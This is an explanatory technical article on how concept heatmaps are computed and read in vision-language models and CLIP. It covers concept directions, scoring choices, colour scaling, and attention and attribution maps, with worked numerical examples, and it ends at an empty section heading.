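# Concept heatmaps in vision-language models: what they show and how they are tested

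## Background: patches, hidden states and concept directions

A concept map colours each small region of an image according to how strongly an AI model's vector for that region points in a direction associated with a concept, such as "person" or "sadness". Red usually marks a high score and blue a low one. Researchers make these maps for vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images together with text, to study what a model encodes about an image and where. The maps take little computation to produce, but they are easy to misread because a region can turn red for several reasons. Telling those reasons apart requires knowing something about how an image enters the model and where the direction came from.

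### From image to visual tokens

Most vision-language models begin with a Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches of P by P pixels, so an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches. It flattens each patch's pixel values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length. It then adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position in the sequence. Without this position vector, the network would have no record of where each patch came from. Even with it, the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout in training.

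The vectors, now called tokens, pass through a stack of layers that change their values but not their length. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of its vector there. Each layer contains a small network that processes every token separately and an attention step that lets tokens take in information from other tokens. For each token, attention computes a weight for every token it can draw on, by comparing learned projections of the two, and then adds a weighted sum of their contents to the token's own hidden state. In a Vision Transformer, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onwards, so the hidden state of a patch of blue sky may soon contain information about the aeroplane in the middle of the picture.

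LLaVA-1.5 is a useful example because it is open and simple, although much stronger models of its kind now exist. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a combination of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) uses it as a baseline because each patch becomes exactly one token. The model pads the image to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.

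The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The connector, a two-layer network, then converts each of these into a vector as long as the ones the language model uses for words. In a version with 5,120 numbers per word, the connector turns 576 vectors of length 1,024 into 576 of length 5,120 (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model (Vicuna) processes the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the text. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that in the smaller of the two released versions, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32. Each patch therefore has more than fifty successive hidden states, and anyone drawing a concept map has to pick one.

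*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how LLaVA places the image tokens before the user's instruction. Vicuna lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the user's question doesn't affect the hidden states of the visual tokens or any concept map made from them. The question can still change which visual tokens the answer draws on.

Training adjusts the connector so that it produces vectors the language model can use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix W that turned the encoder's outputs Z into visual tokens H = WZ. The first stage of training froze everything except W and adjusted it on about 595,000 captioned images until the language model could reproduce the captions. Each caption described a whole image, so this stage provided no labels for individual patches. The second stage trained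 W and the language model together on questions and answers about images.

Other models have the same three parts but a more complicated grid. InternVL-3.5, the second model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder outputs into one visual token, so one square on a concept map covers four patches. It also splits large images into 448-pixel tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. Each tile yields a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, as does the copy. The same object can therefore appear in both a tile's grid and the copy's grid.

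CLIP belongs to a different family of models because it matches images with texts instead of generating text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs to judge which text goes with which image. It compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole text. The image vector comes from an extra token, the class token, which passes through the encoder alongside the patches. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this token gathers information from all the patches by attention. A learned matrix then maps the token's final state into a space that images and texts share, a step that *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) writes as a formula. CLIP measures the match by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling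 both to length one. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

The two families are closely connected because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, dropping the single image vector and keeping the 576 patch vectors. CLIP's training scored only the class token, so it shaped the patch vectors only to the extent that the class token drew on them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues note that features trained this way struggle with pixel-level precision. Concept maps therefore rely largely on an encoder that was never trained to locate things in an image.

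### Four ways to obtain a concept direction

A hidden state with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A concept direction is a vector v in that space, chosen so that hidden states associated with the concept lie further along it than others do. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores each token by the dot product of its hidden state with v. A concept map shows these scores at the tokens' positions in the image. Four methods are commonly used to find v.

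The simplest is a difference of means. Average the hidden states of tokens that carry the concept to get m₁, average those of tokens that do not to get m₀, and take

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,

where the division sets the length to one. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, use a close relative and subtract the mean m of all tokens instead of m₀. If a share p of the pool carries the concept, then m = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and so m₁ − m = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). The two recipes give the same direction as long as both use the same pool. For their colour directions Savietto and colleagues made synthetic images with one coloured shape in varying positions, so that position and background would average out.

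A linear classifier is the more traditional route. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected examples of a concept and a set of random counterexamples, and trained a classifier to separate the hidden states a of the two sets. The classifier finds v and a number b such that

a · v + b > 0 for examples with the concept, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the rest.

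The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, and Kim and colleagues named it a concept activation vector. The classifier rarely separates the sets perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts typical accuracy at 80 to 95%. The vector can also differ from the difference of means, because the classifier is trained only to separate the sets. It therefore uses whichever dimensions best separate these particular examples, and Savietto and colleagues warn that those may be shortcuts.

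It also matters which hidden states go into the classifier. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of the later model LLaVA-NeXT, averages the hidden states of all image tokens before training. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, take the last token of the prompt, which is text. They also replace yes-or-no labels with a graded one, CLIP's similarity between each image and the concept word, and solve a regression:

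w = argmin ‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

Here each row of A is one hidden state, y holds the similarities, λ controls a penalty on large weights, and v is w scaled to length one. Neither procedure fits the direction to individual patches. One can still compute a patch's score along it, which is a reason to check how a direction was learned before trusting a map made with it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

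h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with f = ReLU(Wh + c).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training penalises or limits the number of non-zero f's. Each dictionary vector dᵢ is a candidate concept direction, and fᵢ is its strength in a given token. A researcher names each feature after looking at the images in which it is strongest, so the label is an interpretation of the direction, whereas the two methods above start with a label.

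Text can supply a direction with no example images at all. In CLIP, the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" lies in the same space as the image vectors. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect writes the weights of a linear classifier from a description, with

v = t / ‖t‖, where t is the projected text vector.

The wording matters, since a bare "crane", for example, could mean a bird or a machine. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, wrapping the bare label in a photo phrase raised accuracy by 1.3%, and averaging the vectors of 80 phrasings added another 3.5%. Using v on patches requires sending the patch vectors through the projection that CLIP learned for the class token.

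In a model that writes text, the vocabulary also supplies concept directions. The language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final hidden state with a stored vector for that word, so the stored vector for "dog" can serve as the direction, v = u(dog). The connector converts patches into vectors with the same number of dimensions as word vectors, so visual tokens can be scored along this direction too. However, having the same number of dimensions does not guarantee that the vector for a patch of dog is near the vector for "dog", especially in the middle layers.

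All four methods assume that a hidden state is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of that concept present. Interpretability researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, the hidden state moves along v in proportion to the amount of the concept, and a dot product is a sensible way to measure that movement. The hypothesis is a working assumption that has had a fair amount of practical success. Nicolson and colleagues list methods that drop it and represent a concept as a region of the space or by a non-linear function. Even where the hypothesis holds, a learned direction can respond to things other than its concept.

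### From saliency maps to concept vectors

Heatmaps over images are older than concept directions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how much a class score, say for "dog", would change with a tiny change in each pixel, and displayed the size of that derivative as a class saliency map. In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from pixels to the last convolutional layer. They averaged the gradient of the class score over each of the layer's feature maps, used the averages to weight the maps, added up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. The result was a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time. Chaszczewicz (2023),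 in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the early gradient methods were judged mainly on how good their maps looked. A saliency map can mark a dog's fur without revealing whether colour, texture or shape mattered, and it cannot mark a property like overall brightness, which has no specific location. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, were meant to show which property mattered. Their method measured how a class score changes along the concept direction and reported the share of a class's images for which the change was positive, which gave one number per class and concept rather than a map. For convolutional networks it flattened an entire layer into one vector, so the direction described whole images. A concept map instead applies a concept direction to each patch and leaves out the class score.

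### What a viewer may want to know about a bright patch

Leaving out the class score makes a bright patch on a "person" map ambiguous. A viewer may take it to mean that the patch's vector aligns with the "person" direction, that a person appears there in the picture, or that the model uses the concept.

A patch's vector can align with a concept's direction even when the concept is absent from the image. Goldberg and colleagues discuss an example from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The "animal" and "person" maps highlight the same region, although there is no person in the picture. The score measures only alignment, and the vectors in that region do align with the "person" direction. The "car" map has the opposite error, with many patches of car scoring no higher than the background.

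Whether a model uses a concept is harder to establish, because scores alone cannot show it. Janizek and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from cloudy areas of the lungs in chest X-rays and ignores the marker that a hospital places in the corner of its films. The model's hidden states could still encode the marker. A concept map for the marker would then highlight the corner of the films, even though erasing the marker would not change the diagnosis.

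## How a concept map is computed

Making a concept map takes one run of the model and one small calculation for each visual token. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Run the image through the model and choose a layer.
2. Take the hidden state h of each visual token at that layer.
3. Score h against the concept direction v, using either the dot product h · v or the cosine similarity cos(h, v) = h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖).
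4. Subtract a baseline, if the method uses one.
5. Put the scores back into the grid of the image.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, turn the scores into colours and lay them over it.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, mapped six emotions in photographs of faces this way. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of their models, they used layer 24 of 36. To find a direction for anger, they averaged the hidden states of all visual tokens in each angry face and averaged the results over the faces. They subtracted the mean of the six emotions' averages, removed the directions along which neutral faces vary most, and scaled the result to length one. They then computed cos(h, v) for every visual token of a new face and highlighted the 30% of tokens with the highest values. The highlighted patches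 often covered the brow in angry faces and the mouth in happy ones.

Choosing another layer can change which concept a map shows. Xing and colleagues translated their anger direction into words at two layers of Qwen3-VL. At layer 18, the top words referred to a suit and to family roles. At layer 24, the top words included "brutal", and "happy" and "joy" were among the lowest. A map made at layer 18 would also have been labelled "anger", but the label would have been less justified. For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues chose the layer where the scores best distinguished validation images with the concept from those without it.

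The direction v also depends on the examples used to compute it. Xing and colleagues derived emotion directions from written stories as well as from images. Within a single model, the story and image directions for the same emotion had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, so maps made from the two could look quite different.

### Putting the scores back on the image

Restoring the grid is simple in LLaVA-1.5, where each of the 576 tokens stands for one patch. Counting from 0, token i belongs in row ⌊i/24⌋ and column i mod 24, so token 100 goes in row 4, column 4. But the grid covers the picture that the model received, which may not match the original photograph. For example, padding a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high to a square adds 80 pixels above and 80 below. The padding fills the top three and bottom three rows of the grid, and the photograph occupies the 18 rows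 in between. Stretching all 24 rows over the original will shift the colours away from the objects that produced them. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the image to a square instead, which leaves the edges of the photograph without scores.

Merged tokens make the map coarser. In InternVL-3.5, one token covers four patches, so each score fills a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and the map doesn't show which of the four patches raised it. A map made inside the encoder, before the merge, still has one score per patch.

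Tiling affects both the number and the order of the scores. If InternVL-3.5 cuts a photograph into two rows of three tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole photograph, the model receives seven 16-by-16 grids, or 1,792 tokens, one grid after another. Each score has to go back into its own tile, and each tile into its place in the photograph, which gives a map of 32 rows and 48 columns. Filling the full-width rows in token order would scramble the map. The copy gives a second map, in which each square covers two rows and three columns of the first. The two maps can disagree because the encoder processes each tile separately and the whole scene together only in the copy. Averaging the maps hides the disagreement, so it is safer to show both.

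To enlarge the map, Goldberg and colleagues repeat each score across its whole square and blur the result slightly. They use the blur only for display and pick out the highest-scoring tokens from the original scores. Stronger blurring can produce a contour that seems to trace an ear or a hand, but the map has only one score per token, so any outline finer than a token comes from the blurring.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

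When v has length one, h · v = ‖h‖ cos(h, v). The dot product therefore scales with the length of the hidden state, while the cosine does not depend on it. The table shows how much this can matter, using six invented tokens in a two-dimensional space and v = (0.6, 0.8). The last two columns repeat the calculation after subtracting the mean of the six hidden states, (7.33, −2.17), from each one.

| Token | h | Length | h · v | cos(h, v) | h · v, mean subtracted | cos(h, v), mean subtracted |
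|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.31 |
| B | (0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| C | (10, −5) | 11.2 | 2 | 0.18 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| D | (30, −10) | 31.6 | 10 | 0.32 | 7.33 | 0.31 |
| E | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 | −0.78 |
| F | (−3, −4) | 5 | −5 | −1 | −7.67 | −0.73 |

D has the highest dot product, twice that of A, but only the third-highest cosine, far below those of A and B. D lies at an angle of about 72 degrees to the concept direction v, so its component along v is small relative to its length. But D is more than six times as long as A, so even this component is longer than A itself. A map that highlights the top two tokens would mark D and A using the dot product, and A and B using the cosine. Real visual tokens also differ in length, and some of the longest lie on plain background.

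The dot product suits the assumption that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions. It also suits directions learned from whole-image averages, because the mean of the patch scores equals the score of the mean hidden state, so the map divides the image's score among its patches. The cosine better matches how transformer layers typically use hidden states, since they rescale each one to a standard size first. A later layer would then work with D's direction and ignore most of its extra length. The two measures can produce different maps from the same hidden states, so a caption needs to name the measure.

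Subtracting a baseline moves the zero point. Hidden states in a layer often share a large common component, which can raise or lower every token's score. Subtracting a mean state m from each token's hidden state h gives (h − m) · v = h · v − m · v, so every dot product drops by the same amount, m · v. The order of the tokens stays the same, but C goes from positive to negative and would turn from red to blue on a colour scale centred on zero. The cosine changes less predictably because the subtraction also changes the lengths of the hidden states. A's cosine falls from 1 to 0.31, level with D's, and E replaces F as the token with the lowest cosine.

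The scores also depend on which tokens go into the mean. Goldberg and colleagues centre each layer with statistics from their training images, so a score of zero corresponds to an average training token. The table uses the image's own mean. Dot products centred that way always average zero within the image, so some patches will be positive even if the concept is absent.

The baseline matters most in comparisons between concepts, because m · v differs from one direction to the next. An uncentred "person" map can be redder than an "animal" map simply because m · v is larger for "person". Xing and colleagues got very different results from two scoring rules on whole images. When they ranked the faces in one dataset by uncentred cosine with Qwen3-VL's disgust direction, only 8% of the top 50 showed disgust. When they centred the states and assigned each face to the emotion with the highest dot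 product, they correctly identified 60% of the disgusted faces. Centring may not explain the whole difference, because the second test also compares emotions for each face instead of ranking faces for a single emotion.

### Maps made with words

The logit lens applies a model's vocabulary vectors to hidden states in its middle layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for text models in 2020. Neo and colleagues tried it on the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and looked up the highest-scoring vocabulary entry at each position. On a patterned sweater they found the fragments "swe" and "diam", which they read as the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond".

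Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, turn this into a map for a chosen word. For "cat", they colour each patch by

p(cat | h) = exp(u(cat) · h) / Σ exp(u(w) · h),

where u(w) is the stored vector for word w and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The numerator depends only on the dot product with "cat", but the denominator brings in every other word. A patch can therefore have a higher dot product with "cat" than its neighbour and still be darker. Suppose "kitten" is the only serious competitor. A patch that scores 10 for "cat" and 12 for "kitten" gives "cat" a probability of 0.12. A patch that scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for "kitten" gives it 0.95.

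Esmaeilkhani and Latecki read their maps from the last layer, whereas earlier work took the maximum over all layers. With a maximum, one patch's brightness may come from layer 10 and the next patch's from layer 30. The maps often work poorly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, so Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added a training objective that raises p(cat | h) for patches inside an annotated box around the cat and lowers it for patches outside. This sharpens the maps, but they then describe the retrained model and are poor evidence of what the original model encoded.

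Ranks avoid some of the problems with probabilities. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole vocabulary by score at each visual token. To look for "yellow", it takes the best-ranked form of that word and computes the share of competing colour words that rank below it. If "yellow" ranks above eight of ten competitors, the token scores 0.8, even if many unrelated words rank above all the colour words. The score depends on the list of competitors, so it can show that a patch is closer to "yellow" than to "red" without showing that "yellow" is a strong match.

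A single word may also be too narrow. Unlike text, an image of a bicycle does not contain the word "bicycle", so the concept may spread over several vocabulary directions. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that hidden states usually carry more information about a concept than its name expresses. The study therefore scores a set of directions that can include inflections, synonyms and translations. It also replaces each direction u(w) with Jᵀu(w), where J is a matrix for the layer being examined. This addresses a weakness of the plain logit lens, which applies the final layer's word vectors to states that later layers have not yet transformed.

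### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder gives a different kind of score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained PatchSAE on the tokens of a CLIP image encoder, which has 12 layers and divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. PatchSAE takes each 768-number hidden state from layer 11 and converts it into 49,152 feature strengths. To map one feature, Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the feature's strength there, which leaves the matching patches visible and darkens the rest. In one of their examples, the visible patches show yellow flowers.

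Feature strengths are cut off at zero. If a feature had v as its direction and −3 as its learned offset, the six tokens in the table would have strengths of 2, 1, 0, 7, 0 and 0. C, E and F would look identical on the map, although their dot products were 2, 0 and −5. The cut-off removes a lot of weak background, but also any weak trace of the concept. It does not correct for long tokens, so D is still the brightest.

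### CLIP text directions and patch-to-CLS contributions

The usual way to compute a concept map with CLIP is to project each patch's final state into the space shared with text, then take the cosine similarity between the result and the phrase's vector. CLIP's training scored only the class token, so the final patch states may not be the best place to look for information about each patch.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, look at what each patch passes to the class token. In an attention step, the class token receives a sum with one term for each token in each attention head, a head being one of several attention calculations that run in parallel. They keep the terms that come from patch i and project them into the space shared with text:

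cᵢ = Σ W_proj (aᵢ W_OV LN(xᵢ)), summed over heads.

Here xᵢ is the patch's hidden state and LN normalises it. W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head copies from a token, aᵢ is the class token's attention weight on patch i, and W_proj is CLIP's learned projection. Both aᵢ and W_OV differ between heads. Comparing cᵢ with the text vector for "dog" gives the patch's score.

For the same image, model and phrase, the first CLIP map scores each patch's own vector at the end of the encoder, while the second scores what the patch adds to the image vector in one attention step. If the class token gives a dog patch almost no weight, the dot product of the patch's contribution with the text vector for "dog" is close to zero, however clearly the patch shows a dog. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the first method scored the area outside an object slightly higher on average than the object itself,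 while contributions from the last layer scored the object higher.

The choice of measure also matters here, because with a single head the weight aᵢ only changes the length of cᵢ and so cancels out of a cosine. With several heads, the weights affect the cosine because they set how much each head's term adds to cᵢ. Contributions also leave out indirect routes, such as when one patch passes information to another in an early layer and the second patch then passes it to the class token.

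### When the question affects the map

In most current models that write text, including LLaVA, a concept map cannot show which parts of the image the model used to answer a question, though users may expect it to. This is because the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Neo and colleagues describe the mask M that enforces this rule. The model adds M to its comparison scores between tokens before converting them into attention weights. M is 0 when a token draws on itself or an earlier token and −∞ when it would draw on a later one. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so a visual token gives zero weight to every word of the question. This holds at every layer, and the other part of each layer processes each token separately, so the question cannot affect the visual tokens.

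A researcher can compute a "dog" map for a photograph once and reuse it for any question that follows the image, because the causal mask stops visual tokens from drawing on later text. Veikherman and colleagues rely on this when they study LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. The mask also applies among the visual tokens, so inside the language model each patch can draw only on the patches before it. The image encoder has usually already mixed the patches in both directions.

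Text placed before the image can change the map. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the hidden states of an object as h(o, p), a function of the object o and the prompt p. In a model with a causal mask, these states can depend on the prompt only if some of it comes before the image. To explain the poor maps in Qwen2.5-VL, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki suggest that visual tokens lose their local content as they mix with text. But in the layout they describe, the instructions follow the image, so under a causal mask only earlier text, such as a fixed system message, could mix into the visual tokens directly.

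### Attention maps

An attention map colours each patch by the attention weight that another token gives it. Veikherman and colleagues, for example, measure the attention from a word in the question to the visual tokens inside and outside an object's box, and compare it with their vocabulary-based scores. Such a map can change with the question because the token giving the attention comes after the image. Each head in each layer has its own map.

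An attention map is calculated without using a concept direction. The attention weight determines how much a token takes from a patch, and W_OV determines what it takes. A head could give most of its weight to a patch but copy only the patch's position or colour, in which case the patch would be bright on the attention map but contribute nothing along the "dog" direction. A patch can also align closely with "dog" and receive little attention from the token.

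### Attribution maps

An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input affects a single number that the model produces. This number can be a class score, as in the saliency maps of the 2010s, or a concept score. Using a concept score causes confusion, because a "sadness" attribution map and a "sadness" concept map may use the same direction and colours.

*Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, a blog post with code, uses gradients to produce a concept map. Its author passed labelled photographs through a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features and averaged the feature strengths for each emotion to obtain an emotion direction. The autoencoder takes one vector for the whole image, so there are no patch scores. The author instead used SmoothGrad, which makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel in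 each copy, and averages the absolute values. Averaging reduces the speckle that single gradients produce, although the author notes that some artefacts remain. Because the values are absolute, the map does not distinguish pixels that would raise the score if they became brighter from pixels that would lower it.

LIME, a perturbation method, hides many random combinations of image regions, records the score each time, and fits a linear model that assigns a weight to each region. Goldberg and colleagues applied LIME, Grad-CAM and seven other methods to the average cosine similarity between an image's tokens and a target vector. With the general "person" direction as the target, LIME gave high values to broad areas of one photograph, including jars and pans. When they replaced the target with the average of that image's own highest-scoring "person" tokens, the map concentrated on the person.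 The first map didn't isolate the person, but it could still be a correct explanation of the average similarity, because kitchen objects may well raise similarity to a "person" direction learned from everyday photographs.

A two-patch example shows how a concept map and an attribution map can differ. Patch 1 shows a dog and enters a layer with a "dog" score of 5. Patch 2 shows grass and enters with a score of 0. The layer adds a copy of patch 1's score to patch 2's, so both leave with 5. A concept map computed from the layer's output colours the two patches equally.

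A perturbation map explains the average score, which is also 5, by covering one patch at a time and setting its incoming score to 0. Covering the dog lowers the average to 0, while covering the grass leaves it at 5, so the map attributes the whole average to the dog. A gradient map uses the derivative of the average and produces a third result. The average equals s₁ + s₂/2, where s₁ and s₂ are the incoming scores of the dog and the grass, so the derivative is 1 for the dog and 0.5 for the grass. The grass appears half as bright as the dog although it contributed nothing, because the gradient measures how a small change to the grass would affect the average.

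Each of the three maps correctly measures a different quantity. The concept map shows where the information is after the layer, the perturbation map shows where in the image it came from, and the gradient map measures sensitivity. They differ because the layer moved information between patches. The difference can vanish if attribution stops at the layer where the concept map is made. For example, when the score is an average dot product with v, its gradient with respect to each of the N hidden states is v/N. Multiplying that by the hidden state h gives h · v / N, which is the concept map scaled by a constant.

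Even a perfect attribution of a concept score does not show whether the model used the concept in its answer. Finding that out requires attributing the answer's score instead. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA whether an object was in the image and attributed the score of the answer "Yes" to the visual tokens. They used integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The resulting map depends on the question and uses no concept direction.

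*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of map for image classifiers. One map scores each location for the presence of a concept such as "yellow beak". The other traces the class score back through the network to find which locations contributed to it through the channels linked to the concept. Multiplying the maps leaves a region bright only if it scores high on both, so a beak that did not contribute to the class score is dark. *ConEx* produces these maps only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues consider localised concept explanations for Vision Transformers an open problem, because a token's position in the grid does not guarantee that its contents came from that part of the image.

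## Reading the red and blue regions

On most concept maps, red marks scores above some middle value and blue marks scores below it. The middle value varies from map to map, so the same score can be red on one map and blue on another.

On a zero-centred scale, blue means a negative score. If the researcher has first subtracted the image's average score, blue means below that average. With per-image scaling, the middle of the scale is halfway between the image's lowest and highest scores, so blue means only that a score is closer to the lowest than to the highest.

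The table applies all three scales to the dot products of tokens A to F from the earlier example. Colour values run from −1 (deepest blue) to 1 (deepest red). The first two scales reach their deepest colours at scores of −10 and 10.

| Token | Score | Zero-centred | Image average subtracted | Scaled per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 (pale red) | −0.07 (pale blue) | −0.07 (pale blue) |
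| D | 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0 (neutral) | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| F | −5 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Token C scores 2, which is pale red on the zero-centred scale. With per-image scaling, the midpoint is 2.5, halfway between −5 and 10, so C turns blue.

With per-image scaling, one extreme score can also change the colours of all the other tokens. D scores 10 mainly because its hidden state is so long. Without D, the scores would run from −5 to 5, the midpoint would be 0, and C would be clearly red. An extremely low score shifts the other tokens toward red. If F scored −50, the midpoint would drop to −20 and the other five tokens would all be red, including E, which scores 0. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes this problem in heatmaps from image classifiers, where an exceptionally low minimum could make almost the whole image count as the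 object.

Scaling the dot products separately for each image also hides the baseline. Subtracting a mean hidden state shifts every score by the same amount, including the minimum and maximum, so the colours don't change.

For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues use a zero-centred colour scale with the same limits for all test images that contain the concept, so a reader can compare shades of red between those images. They scale the positive and negative sides separately, so with limits of −5 and 10, a score of −5 gets the deepest blue, while a score of 5 gets only a medium red. The limits differ between concepts, so a "person" map can be darker than a "dog" map even if "person" did not score higher.

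### Why every image can have a red region

With per-image scaling, the highest score in an image gets the deepest red whatever its value. Suppose the scores on a "person" map of an empty beach range from −3 to −1. The patches at −1 will be as red as the highest-scoring patches on a face in a photo of a crowded street, even though their negative scores mean they point away from the "person" direction.

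De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measured the effect in a convolutional network they had trained on images with small artificial tags. For each tag, they made maps with values from 0 to 1 for 200 images that contained it and 200 that did not. When they scaled each map separately, maps of images without the tag averaged 0.44 for one tag and 0.27 for another. They also tried limits fixed in advance for each tag, taking the upper limit from example images with the tag and the lower limit from images without it. With these limits, the averages fell to about 0.003 and 0.001.

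On images that contained the tag, the two methods matched its true position about equally well, so a test that used only those images would have missed the problem. The same arithmetic applies to a vision-language model, but the size of the effect will depend on the scores.

De Santis and colleagues set negative scores to zero before scaling, and so do Elisha and colleagues, who then divide by a reference value from each concept's positive examples and cap the result at 1. Every image uses the same reference for a given concept, so brightness is comparable between images. When either kind of map is colored on a blue-to-red scale, blue marks regions whose original score was zero or negative.

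### What blue leaves open

Even on a zero-centred scale, a blue patch may contain the concept. Goldberg and colleagues compared tokens that lie on a labelled concept with tokens from images without it. They excluded background tokens from images with the concept because attention may have carried information about the concept into them. The scores from images without the concept were roughly normally distributed around zero, so about half of the patches in such images would be some shade of red and half some shade of blue. Many tokens on the concept scored in the same range.

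Goldberg and colleagues write that negative scores "suggest opposition or absence". Their distributions give little support for absence, because tokens from images without the concept typically score just above or below zero. A strongly negative score suggests that a patch is unusual, but in what way depends on how the researcher obtained the direction. A direction computed as a difference of means points away from whatever the counterexamples have in common. If the counterexamples for "beach" are mostly city streets, a deep blue patch may look like a street, which isn't really the opposite of a beach.

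Xing and colleagues translated both ends of each of their emotion directions into words, and the low ends, shown in blue, varied in how well they matched the emotion's opposite. In Qwen3-VL, the low end of happiness gave words for despair and crying, which fit the idea of an opposite, but the low end of surprise gave words for tears, pain and torment. For disgust, the low end included words for "picture book" and "illuminate" in Qwen3-VL, "clean" in InternVL3.5, and "tears" and "warm" in Ministral-3. A deep blue patch on a disgust map could therefore mean something different in each model.

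Reading blue as the opposite of red is more reasonable for a concept with two ends, such as valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. A researcher can subtract the average for unpleasant examples from the average for pleasant ones and check that neutral examples score near zero. Blue then indicates unpleasantness rather than just a lack of pleasantness.

Xing and colleagues found some evidence that models contain such an axis. They computed the axis along which their six emotion directions differ most and compared each emotion's position on it with human ratings of valence. Across 21 combinations of model and training material, the median correlation was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.47. The second axis matched arousal, meaning how calm or excited an emotion is, less closely, with a median correlation of 0.58. Each correlation is based on only six emotions. The calculation also doesn't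 determine which end of the axis is positive, so red could mark either the pleasant or the unpleasant end until the sign is set. Xing and colleagues set it using the human ratings.

On CLIP maps, blue can mark the object named in the text. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) describes maps from several CLIP encoders in which the background scores higher than the named object. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) marks the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens in example images. The lowest cluster on the object, while the highest are scattered, mostly over the background. CLIP's training did not score individual patches, so it did not prevent this.

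*AnchorPrune* (2026) uses this reversal to choose which visual tokens to keep in LLaVA-1.5-7B when discarding some to save computation. A version that prioritised tokens with low CLIP similarity to the text scored 85.8 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, while a version that prioritised high similarity scored 80.2. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, the two versions scored 56.1 and 56.0. The reversal therefore seems to matter for finding objects, but these results do not justify flipping the colours of every CLIP map.

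### How well high scores separate

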